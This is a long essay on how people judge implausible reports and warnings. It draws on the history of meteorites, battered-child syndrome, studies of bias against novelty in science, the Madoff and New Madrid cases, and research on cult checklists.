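Most people who saw a meteorite land were farm workers. They often took the stone to a priest, nobleman or official, who might pass it on to a scientist. In 1769 the French Academy of Sciences received three such stones from independent sources, and its historian noted how alike they were. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analyzed one of them, which several workers had seen fall near Lucé. They reported in 1772 that it had not come from the sky, and added that "true physicists" had always doubted such stones.

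In 1771 the academy received a paper on a fireball, which everyone accepted as a real event. We now know that fireballs and falling stones are parts of the same phenomenon. Westrum attributes their different treatment to who could see them. A fireball may be visible over thousands of square miles, so scholars saw fireballs themselves, while only a few villagers would see a stone land.

The savants also had good reason to distrust villagers on this subject. Many people collected "thunderstones", which they believed had fallen with lightning, and Norwegian peasants thought the stones helped women in labor. Savants had examined thunderstones and recognized two common kinds as fossils and prehistoric tools. A third kind, dark-crusted lumps of mineral, included some real meteorites. But Westrum points out that these were also called thunderstones, and no savant wanted to look foolish by accepting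 one.

### What ridicule did to the witnesses

In 1755 five shepherds in Calabria saw a stone fall from the sky. The Prince of Tarsia told the story to Domenico Tata, an Italian abbé, who could hardly keep from laughing but asked for the stone and a statement from the witnesses. Both impressed him. Friends then warned him that scholars would either attack him or politely hide their disbelief, and he published nothing about the stone for 39 years. He had put it in a library for others to examine, but the library eventually lost it.

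Even official documents were dismissed. In 1790 perhaps 300 people saw stones fall near Barbotan, in the south of France. A professor named Saint-Amand was highly amused and asked for a formal deposition. He received one signed by the mayor and the town attorney, along with a sample. His friend Bertholon, who edited a scientific journal, lamented in print that a whole town had sworn to something "physically impossible".

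In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a short book arguing that the stones reported to fall from the sky were real, that they caused fireballs, and that they came from space. He had no university post, but Westrum notes that other scholars respected him highly. Critics still attacked him from many sides, and one physicist declared that he would not believe in the stones even if one landed at his feet. Chladni withheld the names of physicists who agreed with him to protect their reputations, so his readers could not tell how much support the idea had.

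Westrum borrows Sigmund Freud's comparison of two claims about the center of the Earth. We may ask how to test the claim that it is full of carbonic acid, but if somebody says it is full of jam, we ask what sort of person could think so. Most savants treated reports of falling stones like the claim about jam, and focused on explaining how the witnesses had gone wrong.

### "I would have heard of it"

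John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society, concluded in 1759 that meteors never reach the ground. He had read every account he could find, and he argued that if they did fall, strong evidence would have settled the matter long ago.

Westrum finds two mistakes in arguments of this kind. The "fallacy of complete reporting" is assuming that witnesses report nearly everything they see. The "fallacy of centrality" is assuming that if a report existed, it would have reached you. When Pringle wrote, Tata had kept quiet about the Calabrian stone for about four years, and the Royal Society's own journal had printed an account, in 1718, of a meteor striking the ground in Jamaica. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s were in a similar position when the manufacturer told them it knew of no other overdoses.

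Westrum attributes the savants' mistake to their assumption that they would have heard of such events if they happened, rather than to arrogance. That assumption works for ordinary events, because people report them freely and the news spreads, but it fails for events that witnesses are embarrassed to describe.

### Adding the reports together

Opinion changed when people began to compare reports. Westrum calls this "summation", after the way a nerve cell may ignore one signal but respond to several that arrive together.

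Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether people share strange reports. Suppose a scientist puts the odds that stones fall from the sky at 1 to 10,000, and a sworn report with a sample is three times as likely to reach him if they do as if they don't. One report raises the odds only to 3 to 10,000, so he can reasonably remain unconvinced. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, bringing them to about 6 to 1 in favor. But if ten scientists each receive one report and keep it to themselves, all ten remain at 3 to 10,000, though none has reasoned badly from the evidence he has.

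The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. Villagers who grew up with stories of thunderstones could all make the same mistake, so a hundred of their reports might be little better evidence than one. Details that witnesses would not think to invent are much better evidence.

In 1790 Abbé Stütz, a curator in Vienna, noticed that several stones and lumps of iron from different places came with similar stories, and wondered whether there might be some truth in them. Chladni, who had never seen a meteorite, found Stütz's paper in the town library at Göttingen. He spent three weeks there collecting reports of fireballs and noticed that stones or iron had often fallen after a fireball exploded.

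In London, Sir Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, saw an exhibited stone that had supposedly fallen in Yorkshire in 1795. It resembled stones he had received from a fall at Siena in 1794, so he encouraged the chemist Edward Howard to analyze them. Howard and the mineralogist de Bournon found that stones from different falls had surprisingly similar compositions, and that the iron meteorites contained nickel. When Saint-Amand read about this work, he compared the published descriptions with the Barbotan stones he had owned for eleven years, and the stones appeared to be identical to those described.

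Pierre-Simon Laplace and Jean-Baptiste Biot also helped by suggesting that the stones might come from volcanoes on the Moon. They were wrong, and Chladni had already published the right explanation, but Westrum thinks most scientists needed a cause they found possible before they would accept that stones fell from the sky.

On April 26, 1803, about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle, some 70 miles from Paris. The interior minister, Jean-Antoine Chaptal, asked for an investigation, perhaps only to end the public excitement, and the Institut de France sent Biot. He interviewed dozens of townspeople, studied the stones' chemistry, and searched the area and its factories for anything that resembled them, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jean Baptiste Biot*. He found no match. Biot had already come out in favor of meteorites, but anyone who doubted him could repeat his checks. His report ended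 nearly all the remaining doubt about meteorites.

Scientists therefore changed their minds after they had independent reports to compare, specimens to analyze, and an official on-site investigation. Ridicule can't explain all of the thirty years between Lavoisier's analysis and Biot's, because chemistry had improved enormously in the meantime, as Westrum acknowledges. But the academy had three similar stones in 1769 and could have asked for more.

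### Injuries that nobody had caused

In a 1982 paper, Westrum called an event "hidden" if it is so implausible that people who observe it hesitate to report it because they don't expect anyone to believe them. His main example was parents who beat their small children. The blog post *More on the Scholarship of Sensemaking* (2008) quotes his definition.

In 1946 John Caffey, who ran the X-ray department at a children's hospital in New York, described six infants with bleeding under the skull and several broken bones in their arms and legs. None had a bone disease or a recorded history of injury. Caffey wrote that the fractures appeared to come from injuries, but he did not accuse the parents. *The bones tell a story* (Crane, 2015) describes what came next. Fred Silverman, whom Caffey had trained, reported three more infants in 1953 and warned that parents might hurt a child and deny it. In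 1955 Paul Woolley and William Evans went through the records of a Michigan hospital and found no evidence that some infants just had fragile bones. They also found that the injured infants developed no new injuries while away from home. Even then, Woolley and Evans did not state outright that parents were responsible.

Other doctors seem to have met this work with disbelief and neglect more than with ridicule. They had learned to trust what parents told them, and they found it repugnant to suspect that parents had hurt their children. In the late 1950s C. Henry Kempe, who headed pediatrics at the University of Colorado, saw colleagues diagnose beaten children with rare bone diseases or unexplained bleeding. He and four co-authors, including Silverman, surveyed the country for a year. Seventy-one hospitals reported 302 cases, and 77 district attorneys reported 447.

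"The Battered-Child Syndrome" appeared in 1962, sixteen years after Caffey's paper. The French pathologist Ambroise Tardieu had described 32 cases of cruelty to children in 1860 and later complained that nobody had noticed. Medical writing on the subject goes back to the 1850s, but doctors' responses to it changed dramatically only in 1962, according to Braunold's *Why 1962 Matters in the History of Clinicians' Responses* (2023).

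The hospitals in Kempe's survey had about four cases each that year, so a doctor who saw one or two could take them for a rare disease. Westrum thought the specialists had also made the mistake of centrality. They saw children every day, so they assumed they would have heard if parents were injuring them. He described what doctors knew before the survey as "uncorrelated observations or experiences" (quoted in *Rewriting Weick*, 2008). The survey brought those observations together, as Chladni had done with fireballs.

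Like the stones, X-rays mattered because they did not depend on a witness. The victims were mostly under three and could not explain what had happened. But by 1965 Caffey was warning that an X-ray can't show who injured a child, and later doctors did not always heed such warnings. In 1987 two pediatricians in Cleveland, in the north of England, diagnosed sexual abuse in more than a hundred children, relying heavily on one physical sign. Courts sent most of the children home.

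### Do scientists penalize one another's unusual ideas?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used a real grant competition at an American medical school to test how researchers respond to strange ideas from fellow scientists. They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals, so they had to judge the content.

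The most novel proposals, those that departed furthest from existing research, got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues could control for the applicant's record and the topic in 689 of the scores. In those, the estimated effect of novelty was −2.67 on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.64, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the effect came from the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

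Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misjudge ideas beyond what they know, though they concede that very novel work may be weaker on average. They did not observe the true quality of any proposal, so they can show that evaluators penalized novelty but not that the evaluators were wrong to do so.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to unlikely pairs. According to their summary of the working paper, they followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for fourteen years and found that 11 percent were novel. The most novel 1 percent in each field appeared in journals with impact factors (average citation rates) 18 percent lower than those of comparable papers. For the first three years, these papers were less likely than others to be among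 the most cited 1 percent in their field. From the fourth year they were more likely to reach that group, and over the fourteen years their odds of doing so were 40 percent higher.

Those odds still mean that only about 1.4 percent of highly novel papers became great successes, against 1 percent of the others. An editor who expected a novel paper to fall short of great success was nearly always right. All the papers had also passed peer review, and if referees hold novel papers to a stricter standard, the survivors will be unusually good even if novel ideas in general are not. The delay in recognition is harder to explain away. Anyone who judged these papers by their first three years would have concluded that novelty was a bad sign, and would have been wrong over the next eleven. Citing an unusual pair of journals is also only mildly strange, closer to Freud's carbonic acid claim than to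 his jam claim.

### The flood of false reports

One defense of ridicule is that it keeps out false reports. Westrum accepts that scientists' mistrust and ridicule are "very functional in the ordinary course of affairs", since fraud and error are common in reports of unusual events. He quotes an Edinburgh museum keeper who regularly received the remains of supposed monsters that turned out to be ordinary things. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists may do better to reject anomalous results without investigating them than to spend time tracking down the errors. Many supposed thunderstones in France were fossils or axes, so an academy that investigated all of them would have examined many ordinary objects.

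But ridicule improves the evidence only if it discourages false reports more than true ones. If it silences nine out of ten witnesses of each kind, the remaining reports are no more reliable, and there are fewer of them to compare. It may well discourage true reports more. Tata kept quiet because he had a reputation to lose and knew what savants would think, while a hoaxer or a fanatic has less reason to care. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of witness ridicule silences more often.

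Scientists can also save time by filing a strange report without investigating or ridiculing it. Stütz and Banks could compare meteorites only because somebody had kept them. Other museums had lost theirs or thrown them away.

Westrum asked whether similar problems affect reports of sea serpents and unidentified flying objects (UFOs). The physicist Philip Morrison had already argued that the evidence for UFOs was very different from that for meteorites, and Westrum agreed that nearly all the UFO evidence rests on testimony. In his conclusion, he called it "an open question" how far the meteorite case applies elsewhere.

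The comparison is also weak because ridicule did not stop people from reporting UFOs. The US Air Force collected 12,618 reports between 1947 and 1969, but they included no specimen and no detail that many witnesses shared and would not have invented. The British physicist R. V. Jones cited the lack of any such detail as a reason to reject them. After ten reports of falling stones, chemists found nickel in the stones. Thousands of flying saucer reports have led to no comparable finding, which is evidence against the saucers.

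### When is silence evidence of absence?

Pringle's reasoning was sound in form. Suppose that something really happens, that people see it n times, and that each sighting has a chance r of reaching a particular listener. The chance that he hears nothing is

P(silence if it is real) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If nobody sends in false reports, silence is certain when the thing isn't real, so this figure is also the likelihood ratio of silence.

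| Chance that a sighting reaches the listener | After 20 sightings | After 200 sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 10% | 12% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |

Pringle reasoned as if he were in the top row, where silence almost disproves the claim. If ridicule had put him in the bottom row, with 20 sightings, silence should have lowered his odds that the claim was true by only a third. With 200 sightings, silence would still have been strong evidence against the claim, so it counts for more against common events than against rare ones.

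A listener can't work out r from silence alone, so somebody has to search. H. H. Nininger, a twentieth-century meteorite hunter, found that people were still hiding their finds to avoid embarrassment. The known weight of stones from one Texas fall rose from 68 pounds to 1,500. Silence is much stronger evidence that there is nothing to report after a search like his, or a survey like Kempe's, than before one. The same is true of reports of harm. If a factory docks the pay of workers who report accidents, an empty accident book is almost no evidence that the factory is safe.

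## What can an outsider check instead of strangeness?

Hardly anyone who hears a strange warning can redo the research behind it, but an outsider can often find out who has examined the claim, who profits from it, and whether some part of it can be tested easily. Writers on security, philosophy and physics have listed such signs, but almost none have measured a likelihood ratio for any of them.

### The Cassandra coefficient

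In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on the US National Security Council, studied seven disasters that an expert had predicted in vain, including the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They call such experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They drew 24 factors from these cases, called the "Cassandra coefficient", and grouped them by whether they concern the warner, the decision maker, the issue or the critics. According to a blog run by IBM, users rate each factor as high, medium, low or absent. No formula combines the ratings, and Garber (2017) notes in a review of the book that Clarke and Eddy rely on the analyst's judgment instead.

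Several of the factors concern strangeness. The event may sound outlandish, as an asteroid strike does to people who have seen one only in films, or the warner may have an off-putting personality. Clarke told Big Think that experts grow more strident when people ignore them, and that others then call them obsessive. If so, dismissal may cause an odd manner, as it may have caused Semmelweis's bitterness, so the manner may be poor evidence about the argument.

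The most important factor here is "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to disbelieve anything that has never happened. Robert Ford, the American ambassador in Damascus, warned that terrorists might seize a large territory in Syria and Iraq, including big cities. Clarke says in another Big Think interview that officials thought Ford was exaggerating because no terrorist group had ever done that. ISIS then seized such a territory.

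An outsider can check how many chances an event has had to happen, and whether it has never happened or just not happened lately. "It has never happened" is good evidence if the event has had many chances. If a disaster would strike about once in ten years, the chance of forty quiet years is only 1.5 percent, so forty quiet years are strong evidence that it is rarer than that. If it would strike about once in a thousand years, the chance is 96 percent, so forty quiet years are almost no evidence against that rate. The Fukushima plant had run for about forty years when the tsunami hit it in 2011, but a comparable wave had struck that coast in 869, as the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel in 2009.

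Many of the other factors explain why people ignore a warning but have no bearing on whether it is true. Officials with full agendas, for example, neglect false warnings too. Clarke claims in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that common attributes should allow people to tell a Cassandra from a baseless fearmonger in advance. Seven warnings that all came true can't support that, because they include no false warnings to compare. Even if all seven warners relied on data, most false warners may do so too. Campanario's successful scientists couldn't show whether resistance is a good sign for the same reason. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and his co-author with above-average skill at choosing warnings to investigate, but doubts that they explained how they chose.

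A reader of Clarke's article also pointed out that with enough forecasters, some will be right by luck. Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster, and each disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. About ten will happen. After each one, investigators will find an expert with data whom everybody ignored, although none of the ten knew more than the other 990. Clarke excludes people who predict disasters all the time, but that doesn't help when each expert predicts only one.

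Clarke's most useful advice is to look at what the critics say. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he told an MIT audience that true Cassandras hand their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". An outsider can often see whether the critics answer the argument or just reject it. But a warner can have correct data and still draw the wrong conclusion. Clarke takes seriously the climate scientist James Hansen's forecast of very fast sea-level rise, partly because Hansen's critics never fault his data. By Clarke's account, they say that Hansen is "making leaps of faith". They are objecting to his inference, so correct data can't answer them.

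### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts.

Novices usually can't judge an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can fake the smoothness that often accompanies such answers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the sign helps little where people most need it. In a dispute such as the one over climate change, he expects a well-prepared debater to outperform any genuine expert who isn't also good at debating.

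Goldman's best-known argument concerns counting the experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X and Y stand for two people endorsing a claim, the likelihood ratio of both endorsements is

[P(X if true) ÷ P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) ÷ P(Y given X, if false)]

A guru's followers would agree with him whether or not the claim was true, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Suppose that the guru and other experts are each four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. The guru and his 99 followers then have a combined likelihood ratio of 4, while five independent experts have a ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, so the five can outweigh the hundred. The same discount applies to a movement whose members all repeat one founder's warning and to critics who all repeat one another's dismissal.

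Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One possible exception is a group of followers who used their skill at recognizing competence to choose their leader, since their choice is then evidence about him. Levy objects that scientists depend on one another all the time, and that only someone who knows the field can tell how much dependence is too much. An outsider can still ask whether any of the experts looked into the claim themselves, or whether they all dismissed it automatically, like Alexander's skeptic.

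An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A favorable company-funded report is weak evidence, because such reports are rarely unfavorable. But an interest shows only that an expert had a motive to reach a conclusion, and people with interests are sometimes right.

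Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Somebody who keeps getting such questions right must know something about the subject. This method works only if the forecasts are precise enough to be proven wrong and the forecaster doesn't control the results.

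### How far a web search goes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can judge which scientists to trust about global warming. She ranks people on an eight-step scale of expertise, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to leaders of the relevant field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or plagiarism, and of irresponsibility, such as going to the press before peer review.

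Another bad sign is repeating a claim without answering objections. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution says that no transitional fossils exist. A paleontologist lists the fossils that connect four-legged land animals with whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he hasn't answered. Anderson also checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, and she advises laypeople to suspend judgment until they do.

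These signs work best when the science is settled and somebody is pretending otherwise. In 1965 they would have given mixed results on lead. Robert Kehoe, a leading authority on lead poisoning, ranked higher on the scale than the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was right, but Kehoe also worked for the company that sold the gasoline additive. It would have been reasonable to suspend judgment until the experts agreed, but waiting to act meant leaving the lead in gasoline. Investigating a warning shouldn't have to wait for a consensus.

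Anderson's method also assumes that people respect a consensus once they find it. Cormick and Edelsztein (2026), in *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, accept that the method may work with people who deny that climate scientists agree. They argue that it fails with flat-Earthers and opponents of vaccines, many of whom know that scientists agree but think the agreement is a deception.

Levy's conclusion is harsher. He thinks people can use such signs only to extend trust they already have, because dissenters also have credentials and prizes, and they explain the consensus by groupthink. This is persuasive about disputes that have lasted for years, since, as he remarks, people would usually have already used a clear track record if it could settle the dispute. A new warning is different, because perhaps nobody has made the easy checks yet.

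### Things that aren't so

*Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), a colleague's transcript of a recorded talk that the chemist gave in 1953, describes how honest scientists fool themselves. One of its examples is N-rays, which the physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and detected by watching for a slight brightening in a dark room. The physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, but Blondlot's measurements came out the same.

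Langmuir listed six symptoms of such work:

- The size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of the cause. Ten bricks gave off no stronger N-rays than one.
- The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories contrary to experience.
- They meet every criticism with an excuse made up on the spot.
- The share of supporters rises to about half and then dwindles.

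One of Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science, "fantastic theories", is strangeness under another name. Bauer (2002), in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct*, objects that good science often has Langmuir's symptoms. Physicists claim great accuracy for atomic clocks, modern cosmology is fantastic, and Stanley Prusiner's Nobel-winning work on prions fits Langmuir's description well. Another symptom, the rise and fall of support, is visible only after the dispute is over.

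Still, the first two symptoms suggest that an outsider can ask whether more exposure does more harm, and whether anybody has repeated the measurements without knowing which result to expect. The warning about mobile phones does badly on the first question, since the risk of brain cancer did not rise with years of use. Semmelweis's warning does well, because the gap between the two clinics was enormous and followed the doctors when they exchanged wards. An outsider can't use the symptoms to detect a fraud, who can invent an effect of any size, or a warning that rests on bad reasoning and involves no delicate measurements.

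### The man who said Madoff was a fraud

In the late 1990s Harry Markopolos's supervisor at a Boston investment firm asked him to study the strategy of a competitor, Bernard Madoff. He tried again and again to reproduce Madoff's returns and could not, according to Boston College's *Googled*. He had suspected fraud after "about five minutes", because the graph of the returns rose in a straight line, according to ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC*. From 2000 he repeatedly told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that Madoff's results were impossible.

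Madoff said he bought a few dozen large stocks and used options on a stock index to limit his losses. Such options protect against a fall in the whole market, but not against a fall in the particular stocks he picked. *SEC Failed to Act on Whistleblower's Warnings in Madoff Case* (ASIS International, 2009) describes testimony in which Markopolos argued that the strategy could work only if nearly all of those stocks kept rising.

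Madoff's claimed strategy would also have needed more options than existed. In 2005 one contract on the index covered about $57,000 of stock, so protecting $20 billion, a low estimate of what he managed, would have taken about 350,000 contracts. By Markopolos's count, all investors together held fewer than that.

Most of Goldman's signs favored Madoff. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees, according to WBUR's *Madoff Tipster Harry Markopolos Assails SEC* (2009). Banks and funds trusted him with their clients' money. His track record looked superb, but he had made it up, and much of the trust rested on it, so these signs were not independent of one another or of him. Markopolos worked for a rival, and his claim that one of the most powerful men on Wall Street was a crook sounded far-fetched. He also feared that somebody might try to hurt him.

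Clarke and Eddy count Markopolos among their seven Cassandras, and Clarke blames the SEC's failure on lawyers who couldn't follow the mathematics. But without following it, they could have asked the New York Stock Exchange whether Madoff's trades had taken place, as Markopolos pointed out, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*. Investigators later found that Madoff's firm had made none of its claimed trades for perhaps 13 years, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*.

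Markopolos put the fraud at under $7 billion when he first raised his suspicions, and potential losses were $50 billion when Madoff was arrested in December 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. Even an official who gave the warning a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right should have weighed an expected loss of about $7 million against the cost of a few inquiries.

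### An earthquake on December 3

Iben Browning, an American business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, forecast a 50 percent chance of a large earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, within about two days of December 3, 1990. He thought the pull of the Sun and Moon, which would peak then, could set off a fault that was ready to slip. The warning didn't sound absurd to people in the region, where some of the strongest earthquakes in the recorded history of eastern North America had struck in 1811 and 1812. David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake center at a Missouri university, publicly took it seriously. Press reports said Browning had predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. Schools closed in several states and television crews drove to New Madrid, but no earthquake came.

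An outsider could have started with the base rate. The US Geological Survey now estimates a 25 to 40 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the region over fifty years, or about 1 in 10,000 for any given five days. To justify a 50 percent chance, the tidal peak would have to be about 10,000 times as likely before a large earthquake as at other times. Seismologists had looked for a link between tides and large earthquakes and found at most a weak one. Browning was right about the date of the peak, so the challenge "tell me what's wrong with my data" would not have revealed the flaw in his prediction.

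In October 1990 a panel of earth scientists, working for the council that advised the government on earthquake predictions, reported that Browning's forecast had no scientific basis. The panel also checked the claim about San Francisco and found that he had said only that several large earthquakes would probably occur around the world at about that time. The world has about 150 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more each year, so a forecast like that would come true in most weeks.

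### Which signs separate the two warnings

| Sign | Markopolos | Browning | Favored the true warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation that others can check | Too few options existed | Odds far above the base rate, with no good reason | Yes |
| Expertise in the subject | Knew options trading | Knew zoology and climate | Yes |
| Review by specialists | Those who checked his figures agreed | A panel rejected the forecast | Yes |
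| Track record | None in predicting frauds | Impressive until somebody checked it | Only after checking |
| Interests | Worked for a rival | Sold advice and a newsletter | No |
| Confidence | Certain | Gave even odds | Hardly |
| Doctorate | No | Yes | No |
| Media attention | Little before the arrest | A great deal | No |

The doctorate and the publicity were misleading. Confidence helps very little, because sincere people who are wrong can be as certain as Markopolos was. Two cases with known outcomes can illustrate the signs but can't show how reliable they are. Like Mazur's hallmarks of true alarms, the signs need to be tested on warnings whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

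The weirdness heuristic would have failed on both warnings, because the accusation against Madoff sounded wild and an earthquake at New Madrid sounded reasonable. Specialists could have corrected either mistake by checking early. The SEC never made the simple inquiry that would have exposed Madoff. Browning's forecast had been in the news for most of a year when the panel reported, about six weeks before the predicted earthquake. Many seismologists had thought the forecast too silly to answer, so for months the public heard mainly from Browning's side.

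## Do signs of a cult show that a group's warning is false?

Outsiders who can't judge a warning often judge the group that gives it. If the members live together, revere a founder and use words that nobody else understands, people may call the group a cult and ignore the warning, as some critics do with AI safety circles. But researchers designed the best-known checklists of cult signs to identify high-control groups by how they treat their members, not to test whether the groups' beliefs are true.

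### What the checklists measure

The oldest checklist comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. In the mid-1950s he spent seventeen months in Hong Kong interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist program of confession and re-education. The Westerners had just come out of Chinese prisons, and he talked with each of them for 15 to 20 hours on average. From these interviews he derived eight features of an environment that tries to control people completely:

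- **Milieu control:** leaders control what members hear, read and say.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders arrange events so that they seem spontaneous and serve a higher purpose.
- **Demand for purity:** members divide the world into good and evil, and must strive for a perfection nobody reaches.
- **Cult of confession:** members must confess constantly, even to things they have not done.
- **Sacred science:** nobody may question the basic doctrine, which leaders also present as scientifically exact.
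- **Loaded language:** stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" cut off thought.
- **Doctrine over person:** when a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides who has a right to exist.

Lifton offered these as standards for judging any environment. By the 1980s people were using them to persuade young recruits to leave religious groups, and he heard that cult leaders were studying the same chapter to show that it did not describe them.

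Steven Hassan, an American counselor, joined Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church at 19 and left two years later, after former members persuaded him that Moon was a liar. In 1988 he published the BITE model, named for control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. He tested it in his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2020), by asking 1,044 people to rate how often each of 132 statements had been true of their group. About 83 percent described themselves as former members of a high-control group, and most had grown up as Jehovah's Witnesses or Mormons.

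Hassan then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large set of answers. The main pattern, which he called "authoritarian control", accounted for 35 percent of the variation, and the next for only 7 percent. The statement most closely tied to the main pattern was that the group had an "us vs. them" policy.

This result means that people who reported one kind of control tended to report the others too, but not that the statements can tell a high-control group from an ordinary one. Hassan included some ordinary groups, such as the Boy Scouts, in the list respondents chose from, but he did not compare their scores with those of the other groups. He acknowledges that the survey may have attracted people who already knew his books. *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan*, published in Bitter Winter, makes the same criticisms more harshly. The online magazine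 usually sides with new religions, but it is right that people who already believed a cult had harmed them were likely to confirm the model.

Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994), in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, built a shorter questionnaire from the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. They reached most of them through two American organizations that advised people about cults. The participants rated 112 statements from 1 ("not at all characteristic") to 5 ("very characteristic"). Factor analysis, which also looks for underlying patterns, suggested four kinds of abuse, and the researchers kept seven statements for each:

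| Part of the scale | Typical statements | Average score (7 to 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Leaders dictate members' sex lives and make their decisions | 29.3 |
| Exploitation | Money is a major goal, and breaking the law is acceptable | 23.0 |
| Mind control | Members stay because the group deceives them | 31.6 |
| Anxious dependency | Leaving means damnation, and criticism is evil | 26.5 |

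The total can run from 28 to 140, and the average was 110.7. Chambers and his colleagues had no ordinary groups for comparison, but they cited a 1993 master's thesis in which former members of a church that many people called a cult rated it much higher on all four parts than former members of a mainstream Christian student group rated theirs. They asked for more testing before anyone used the scale for conclusive judgments.

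Later researchers have done some of that testing. Almendros gave a Spanish translation to 61 former members and found three kinds of abuse instead of four. Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira (2023), in *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration*, tested a new scale on 1,480 former members of various groups. These included 534 who had not suffered abuse, which provided the comparison that earlier researchers lacked. Rodríguez-Carballeira (2015) had noted, however, that researchers still did not agree on what defines this kind of abuse.

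All three checklists rely mainly on accounts from people who had left or escaped the groups. These people are the right ones to ask about harm because they know a great deal about how a group treated them. But nobody checked whether the groups' predictions came true, so the scores can't show how often high-control groups give false warnings. A group's warning about a dangerous drug could be right or wrong whether the group scored 28 or 140.

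### Is a cult just an unfamiliar religion?

Critics of the checklists say that one person's cult is another person's religion. A nun could truthfully report that her order governs her sex life, that she lives with the other sisters, and that she gave up her own goals, serves her superiors and consults them about decisions. She might give the convent 35 out of 35 for compliance. Soldiers could report much the same about their army.

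Chambers and his colleagues reasonably reply that their concern is abuse, not new creeds. Their scale also scores compliance separately from the other three kinds of abuse, so a strict group need not get a high total. If the nun answered "not characteristic" to the other 21 statements, her convent would score 35 + 42 = 77, below the scale's midpoint of 84. Hassan replies that his model covers only behavior, so it applies equally to religions, political movements, businesses and couples. He compares this to the law on handling poisonous snakes in church, which protects the belief but not the practice.

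These replies work only if the people answering can separate behavior from belief. The abuse scale includes the statement "Mind control used", which is more a conclusion than an observation. Other signs are a matter of degree. Lifton granted that every group has some loaded language, but said it was much more extreme in the environments he studied.

The sociologist Eileen Barker tested a more dramatic claim, that cults recruit people by irresistible "brainwashing". In the 1970s some British and American parents believed this so firmly that they paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children from the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls obtaining a list of the church's British members, interviewing a random sample, often for eight hours or more, and living in its centers. She also tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend its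 residential workshops near London in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that only 4 percent were full-time members two years later. An American psychologist had followed 104 potential recruits in the United States and found similar results.

Anti-cult groups accused Barker of being a cult apologist. Her figures show that the recruiting methods were not irresistible, and the parents who hired kidnappers would have done better to wait. But a method that most people resist can still work on a few, and a low rate of joining does not show that those few came to no harm. Recruiters elsewhere may also have been more deceptive than those in London. Hassan says the women who recruited him in New York hid that they belonged to a religious group.

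Lifton would have agreed with Barker about the word "brainwashing". In 1961 he had already rejected the popular image of it as an irresistible method, and he thought the term was too vague to be very useful.

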